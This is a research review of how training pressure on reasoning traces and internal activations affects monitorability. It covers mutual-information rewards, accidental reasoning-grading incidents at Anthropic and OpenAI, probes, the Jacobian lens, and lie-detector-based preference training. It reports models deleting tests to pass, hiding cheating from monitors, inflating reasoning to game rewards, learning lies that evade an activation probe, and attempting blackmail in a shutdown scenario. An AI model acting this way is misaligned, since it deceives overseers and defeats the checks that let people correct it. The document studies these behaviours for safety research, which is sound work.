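### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

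Anwar and colleagues also tested a reward meant to keep the reasoning informative. It is based on the conditional mutual information $I(O;Z\mid X)$, which measures how much the reasoning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ for someone who already knows the prompt $X$. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning looks innocent.

The training algorithm estimates it from a group of attempts at the same task. For attempt $i$, with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, the estimate is

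$$\hat I_i = \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_i, x) \;-\; \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_k, x).$$

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own reasoning. The second uses the average probability of the same output after the reasoning of each of the $K = 16$ attempts in the group. The difference is large if the output was likely after its own reasoning and unlikely after the reasoning of the other attempts.

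The table shows an invented example with four attempts by the coding agent. In its first two rows, two attempts delete the test and two fix the program.

| What the four pieces of reasoning contain | Probability of the deletion after its own reasoning | Average over all four | $\hat I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each describes what the agent will do | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| All four are about leap years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
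| All four say the agent will delete the test, and it does | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that deletes the test after writing about leap years earns nothing from this reward. When the reward is combined with a monitor, a cheating agent loses the monitor's approval if its reasoning reveals the cheat, and loses the mutual-information reward if its reasoning is uninformative. But the last row shows that an agent that cheats on every attempt gains nothing by being open about it, because its output is predictable whatever it writes.

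The reward kept the monitor accurate on the Python and maths problems, even though it included the monitor's verdict. The model stopped cheating on the Python problems and never started cheating on the maths problems. The effect was weaker in the Lean environment, where the model still cheated at a noticeable rate and the monitor's accuracy held up less well.

On the first two tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did under a reward that used the true labels. That reward gave the model +1 when the monitor judged it correctly and −1 when it didn't, so a model earned more by cheating openly than in secret. Grading reasoning therefore doesn't always make it less honest, though rewarding innocent-looking text does encourage the model to hide its cheating.

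The mathematics behind the method also shows what it can't guarantee. If $Y$ is the property that a monitor looks for, such as cheating, then the best possible monitor gains at most

$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

in accuracy by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. If $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is 0.02, for example, the gain is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. But the reward raises $I(O;Z\mid X)$, which also counts whatever the reasoning reveals about the output apart from cheating. Subtracting that leaves the part that helps the monitor:

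$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(O;Z\mid X) - I(O;Z\mid X,Y).$$

Reasoning may show which file the agent will edit but not whether the edit is honest. Such reasoning raises both terms on the right by the same amount and doesn't help the monitor. The monitor may also misread useful information because of the form it is in.

A model could also earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its reasoning traces contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt included the information that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, this rose to 55.1%. Anwar and colleagues stress that a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts and that the copying made little difference to the estimated mutual information. Those points are fair for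 this model, but the increase in copying suggests that a model that is told how its reasoning is scored will change what it writes to raise the score.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes making this kind of training a standard stage after a model's main training. It argues that the main training shapes reasoning to produce high-reward outputs, while a monitor uses that reasoning to predict something about the outputs. With the same measure of mutual information, its method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including some trained under pressure from a monitor.

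### Anthropic's accidents

Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read a model's reasoning. Its risk report on Mythos Preview describes a technical error that gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to score how good a response is. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

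Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing, or to keep a secret while it writes. In one test, the model has to carry out a hidden side task without being caught. It succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for previous models. This small but notable rise could equally come from the model being more capable.

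Redwood Research lists two earlier errors of this kind. A separate bug had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders, in fewer than 0.01% of samples but mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood thinks looking at exactly what the reward function received in 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. A random sample of 100 would miss an error that affects 8% of episodes only about one time in 4,000 ($0.92^{100}$), but it would miss an error that affects 0.01% of them 99% of the time. Redwood therefore also suggests an automatic test, in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

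The problem continued in later models. According to a news item carried by Webull, Anthropic estimated the leakage at 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, described this as a lower bound, and was introducing controls to get it below 0.1%. The figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the exposure among several training lapses that the company chose to reveal.

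These percentages measure exposure, which isn't the same as pressure. A program that receives the reasoning but checks only the final spreadsheet puts no pressure on the reasoning, while a preference model that reads everything might put a lot on it. Without knowing how much the scores depended on the reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether 8% was worse than 2.7%.

### OpenAI's accident and Redwood's review

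When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the same mistake. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during some of their training. It found these cases by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

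OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's response to a draft that OpenAI shared, describes two main lines of evidence. First, seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not that of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the Instant model's monitorability score.

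The review mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its author estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders, but it would look much the same if the training had removed something rare from the reasoning.

Redwood illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowers the reward only there. The share of all trajectories with a lowered reward is then

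$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%,$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review misprints this as 1.5 in 10,000.) In a training run as large as DeepSeek's for R1-Zero, with about 5.3 million graded answers, that would be about 80 answers. Over time, the model could learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning and otherwise write as before. The monitorability score would hardly move, because it measures whether a monitor can predict things like cheating and the use of hints.

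Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model if it tried to do something damaging that needed planning, but the developer would know less about the model's motives. Redwood's author thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training made the models suppress concerning material of this kind. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely too, but couldn't share their reasons.

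How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. According to the review, the analysis is very reasonable if its unsupported statements are true. The analysis would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of publishing results selectively.

### How much pressure does damage

The clearest damage appeared in experiments where the monitor's verdict counted in every attempt. Even there, the damage took about a quarter of the training run to appear in OpenAI's experiment and about 400 steps on Anwar and colleagues' Python problems. A released model whose graders accidentally saw a few per cent of its reasoning has been under much weaker pressure, but usually for far longer.

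The simplified model from the start of this section suggests that if a penalty applies to only 1.5% of attempts, training takes about 67 times as long to have the same effect as a penalty on every attempt, because the average penalty is 1.5% as large. The effect still builds up unless something else in training rewards the model for the text it is losing. Redwood similarly assumes that a small influence on the reward changes the reasoning in proportion to its size. Its author knows of no strong evidence against this, but thinks that teams at the leading companies probably know more.

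The total amount of training therefore matters, and OpenAI treats that number as a commercial secret. Redwood tries to put a limit on the pressure anyway. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Those two might well disagree 3% of the time, so an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the number affected could be as high as

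$$1\% \times 1.5\% \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}.$$

At 0.1% disagreement, which Redwood also considers plausible, the figure would be 150 million. Redwood thinks that even a scaled-down amount like this may exceed the amount of reinforcement learning in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines, and it would have been applied to a more capable model.

OpenAI's best reply is a set of experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one of them graded reasoning in more samples than the accident affected in any released model, and the properties OpenAI tested, including how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change substantially. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties.

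The kind of feedback may matter as much as the amount. Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to make the cheating less noticeable. After a single rewrite, the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough to raise a serious alarm. When Mythos Preview could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40% of the cheating fell below that level. The test involved editing rather than training, and Anthropic considers it unrealistically severe because the company doesn't train against that monitor. But the result fits the others, in which monitors fail after a model has had many chances to adjust to them.

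No one yet knows how much grading it takes to remove a rare admission, such as a model's occasional mention of a goal its developers wouldn't want it to have. A property that shows up in one attempt in a thousand could respond to training quite differently from one that shows up in every attempt. Redwood has asked OpenAI to repeat its experiments with rare properties.

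## Feedback on a model's internal activations

A developer who grades only text, however carefully, may improve the text without changing the model's behaviour. The developer could instead base feedback on the model's activations, which could in principle distinguish between two computations that produce the same text. Karnofsky calls this approach internals-based training.

### Why supervise the computation

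Byrnes, who prefers this approach over supervising steps, wants a system that avoids dangerous actions because it doesn't want to take them. He thinks the brain-like AI he expects would learn by "finders keepers", meaning that if several goals explain past rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the first one it finds. For example, an agent rewarded for truthful reports might learn either to tell the truth or to say what its auditor believes. If the auditor is always right during training, more rewards of the same kind won't distinguish between these goals.

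Byrnes therefore thinks developers would still need a way to change a system's motivations from the inside, even if process-based supervision worked as intended. Reading internals would also let overseers reward honesty in cases like his $225 laser safety standard, where they can't otherwise tell whether the system is really unsure. Karnofsky is less convinced that the method is necessary. He thinks there is a significant chance that internals-based training will fail and the danger it addresses will not materialise.

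Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had earlier proposed an overseer that could inspect a model's internals during training. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Hubinger warns that leaving the chain of thought ungraded is not a complete safeguard, because a smart enough deceptive model can avoid revealing its deception there.

### What developers can read today

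The simplest reader is a linear probe. It takes the activations $h$ at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that some property, such as deception, is present. If $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the score is $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, so $p$ is about 0.82. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

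To fit $w$ and $b$, researchers run the model on examples they have labelled as honest or deceptive and record $h$ for each. They adjust $w$ and $b$ to make $p$ high on deceptive examples and low on honest ones, usually with a penalty that keeps $w$ small. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector this way in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using activations from a model's middle layer at the last token of each answer.

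A probe tests only for the property its designers chose, and they need labelled examples to fit it. It is also correlational, so it may detect information that the network contains but doesn't use.

Learned features don't require researchers to choose the question in advance. A method called sparse dictionary learning finds a large set of directions $d_i$ such that

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

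with only a few of the amounts $a_i$ above zero at any time. Someone still has to work out what each direction represents, typically from the texts that activate it most. Training the dictionary is expensive, and the features aren't always better for detection. Cundy and Gleave found that a lie detector built on them did worse than one built on the raw activations.

Other tools turn activations into sentences. Anthropic used this approach to study Mythos Preview's unwritten reasoning about a grader. Sentences can express relationships between concepts, but these tools take more compute to run and can produce plausible descriptions that don't match the activations.

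### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a cheaper tool that also produces words. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in the activations at token $t$ affects the network's final layer at that token and later ones, $t' \ge t$. They average this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

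Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the text. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer", and when the researchers replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model said rugby.

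The lens captures only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation, but this part has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. Swapping it put the substitute concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the two parts to thoughts a person can describe and the processing that adjusts their posture.

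The researchers also tested whether these representations affect more serious behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut the assistant down. Early in the scenario, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding directions and related ones from the network cut the rate at which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%. It also increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. An overseer who rewarded the original good behaviour might therefore have been partly rewarding the model's recognition of a test.

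The lens has limits that matter for training. It identifies only concepts that fit in a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate. For example, "delete" and "test" might appear together whether the model is planning to delete a test or reasoning that it shouldn't. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues also found that routine computations can bypass the representations the lens reads, so a bad habit that training has reinforced often enough might bypass them too. They recommend using the lens alongside other monitoring methods and don't claim it is sufficient.

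### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Suppose a network has only two activations. When the model lies they are $(4, 0)$, and when it tells the truth they are $(0, 0)$. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$ gives a lie a score of 2 and the truth a score of −2. If a developer penalises high scores, the model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, or by moving the same information to the second activation when it lies, giving $(0, 4)$. The probe now gives the lie a score of −2, the same as the truth. A new probe that reads the second activation would detect the lie, but the model might also store the information in a form that doesn't let any linear probe separate lies from truth.

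How the developer uses the score affects which of these is easier to learn. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probe's output when a policy with weights $\theta$ writes text $y$ in response to task $x$. The average penalty can fall in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)\big].$$

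The first term changes which texts the policy writes. The second changes the activations behind a given text.

A developer who puts the probe's score in the reward uses only the first term. The policy makes several attempts, and training favours those with lower scores. With the weights fixed, the same text always produces the same activations, so the reward can differ only between different texts. Activations may still shift as a side effect when training changes the weights.

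Backpropagating through the probe uses the second term. The optimiser calculates how each weight in the network affects the probe's output and changes the weights to lower it. The effect of the activations on that output is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p(1-p)\,w,$$

so the optimiser learns exactly which direction the probe is reading. This is more direct feedback on the computation, but it also makes it easier to move the information out of the probe's view. If the model's later layers rely on the direction $w$, pushing activations away from it may change the behaviour too.

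A developer can block the second route by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, because training the policy can't change the frozen copy's activations for a given text. But the probe then measures how the original model represents the text, not the computation that produced it. The policy can still learn to use wording that the probe scores incorrectly.

### A lie detector in the labelling process

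Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector helps decide which answers a model should learn from. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened recently. According to its records, the app had recommended unsuitable content to children. In the truthful answer the app admits this, and in the deceptive one it says everything has been normal.

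They fitted the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2, because the simulated labellers liked undetected lies better than the truth. These values determined how often labellers preferred one answer to another. An undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time:

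$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73.$$

A detected lie rarely won. (The paper puts its chance at 5%, but the stated values give about 12%.)

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these preferences with two algorithms. In GRPO, the model wrote its own answers, and a reward model trained on the labels scored them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model was trained on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it couldn't try out new lies.

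With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. The model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. With DPO, the model lied in fewer than 25% of its answers when the detector was realistic.

A simple calculation suggests that the GRPO model learned which lies would get through. If the detector catches a share $q$ of lies and the model can't predict which, a lie is worth on average

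$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q.$$

The expected reward for lying exceeds the 1 point for telling the truth only if $q$ is below one third. With $q$ at 57%, lying at random would be worth about 0.29 points. The model lied anyway, and nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold. The detector read the original model's activations, so the trained model must have evaded it through the text it wrote.

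The penalty for drifting from the starting model also affected how often the model deceived. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Those answers became more formulaic as the penalty weakened. The result with a strong penalty is less reassuring for leading models, because developers have been using weaker penalties to train reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a penalty that had a hundredth of this experiment's default weight.

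Many of the deceptive model's answers evaded detection but still scored well above honest ones, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. However, the starting model had already learned to be fairly honest, and the researchers studied only one dataset and models of up to 8 billion weights.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking each claim with a large model and web search is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate those checks.

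One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response. Separate probes score retractions and corrections. During training, these probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so an unreadable response gets a low reward even if its probe score is high.

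The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections placed in an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model answers. The untrained model had a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and corrections inserted into its answers. The 58% figure also involves generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. Even then, the monitor caught only 56% of false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those.

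Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with $344,000 for the checks the probes imitated, which used a large model with web search. The probes were also better than Gemma's written grades at choosing among 256 responses, by nearly 15 percentage points. This supports one part of the case for internal feedback, since the activations contained useful information that was missing from the written grades.

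The researchers looked for signs that the model had gamed the reward. It still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so the grading could miss errors it shared with the probes. The researchers checked some results by hand to reduce that risk.

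### Comparing preference training with backpropagation

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both preference training and backpropagation on a version of Gemma with 1 billion weights. Toxicity is easy to detect from text without a probe, so they could check what the probes missed.

For preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each toxic comment. A probe or an ordinary text classifier chose the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the first. For backpropagation, the researchers trained the model to imitate toxic comments while adding the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss:

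$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,p(h).$$

The text was fixed, so the added term could act only on the network's activations for that text.

Afterwards, they tested probes held out of training and new ones fitted to the trained model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic response higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

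| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation without a probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation with backpropagation through probes | 35% | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22–23% of prompts. Preference training reduced this rate. Training the model to imitate toxic text raised it, and backpropagation only slightly limited the increase. Backpropagation also slightly lowered the AUC of the probes used in training, from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, but new probes still detected toxicity well. Wehner and Fritz suspect that backpropagation lets the model evade a particular probe, whereas preference training encourages it to keep the information the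 probe uses.

Surprisingly, probes lost the most accuracy after training with the text classifier, which used no probe. If this result replicates, keeping an interpretability tool out of training doesn't guarantee it will keep working. But the researchers ran each kind of training once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the 14% and 11% figures differ by only three responses. The imitation and preference experiments also used different text and objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of backpropagation.

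The probe's design may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models can learn to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning but that two more complex designs resisted evasion.

### Changing internals without scoring them

Gurnee and colleagues tried to change a model's internal reasoning without putting an interpretability tool in the training signal. They took 10,000 partly completed tasks, interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 at a random point in each, and asked it to reflect on what it should do. They trained it to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. They never scored how the model continued the task during training, and they didn't ask it to reflect when they tested it.

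In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and inserted a fake one. After training, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and the Jacobian lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the model answered. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, dishonesty rose to 0.22. These directions therefore seem to have contributed to the improvement, which the lens reading alone couldn't show. In a second test, training reduced deception from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing similar directions raised it only to 0.23, so a large part of that improvement came from something else.

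This method gives feedback on text that the model writes after an interruption, and relies on that text sharing representations with the model's ordinary reasoning. The lens is not used in training and can help check the result. It is still unclear whether the method works for more specific traits, or for a model that can talk about principles without acting on them.

### Whether to train on interpretability at all

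Mowshowitz thinks developers should never use interpretability tools in training. A model produces an output X by some method M, and a tool T lets people examine M. His rule is to train only on X, because training on T teaches the model to defeat it, and developers can then no longer see the behaviour they most need to see. He quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

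Mowshowitz's essay draws on OpenAI's experiment with grading written reasoning, which is only indirect evidence about activations. A model can change its written reasoning by choosing different words, whereas changing an internal representation may disrupt computations that depend on it. But training can alter activations too, and a developer can't check them just by reading. Cundy and Gleave provide more direct evidence for Mowshowitz's concern, since their model learned to lie in ways that an activation-based detector missed.

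Prasad and colleagues respond to this concern by arguing that a frozen reader and separate checks on the text made it easier for their model to learn the desired behaviour than to evade the probe. They acknowledge that more training could change this. Cundy and Gleave also think this kind of training can be useful, provided the detector catches over 90% of relevant lies, the algorithm doesn't explore much, and the model stays close to an honest starting point. They expect developers to adopt similar methods to save money on labelling, whatever the risks.

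A developer could lose more if a probe for deception stops working than if a probe for factual errors does. People can still look up facts, but a deception probe may be the only evidence that a model's stated reasons are false, and its loss would be much harder to notice. Yet Byrnes thinks feedback on behaviour is least adequate for preventing deception. The experiments so far don't settle the disagreement. The most successful ones used activations mainly to judge text, so they provide little evidence that developers can directly train a capable model's motives without making those motives harder to detect.

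Developers can compromise by training with some tools and reserving others for auditing, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. A second probe fitted to the same examples may miss the same things as the first, so a different kind of tool is probably better for auditing. Fitting new probes after training also helps, but it requires correct labels for the trained model's behaviour. A text classifier can supply those labels for toxicity, but for deception the developer needs some other way to know when the model is lying.

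A reserved tool can also lose its independence if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as optimisation pressure. Suppose each new version is still deceptive and has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%. Developers can reduce this risk by finding out why a version failed before they train the next, and by reserving another tool for the final decision.
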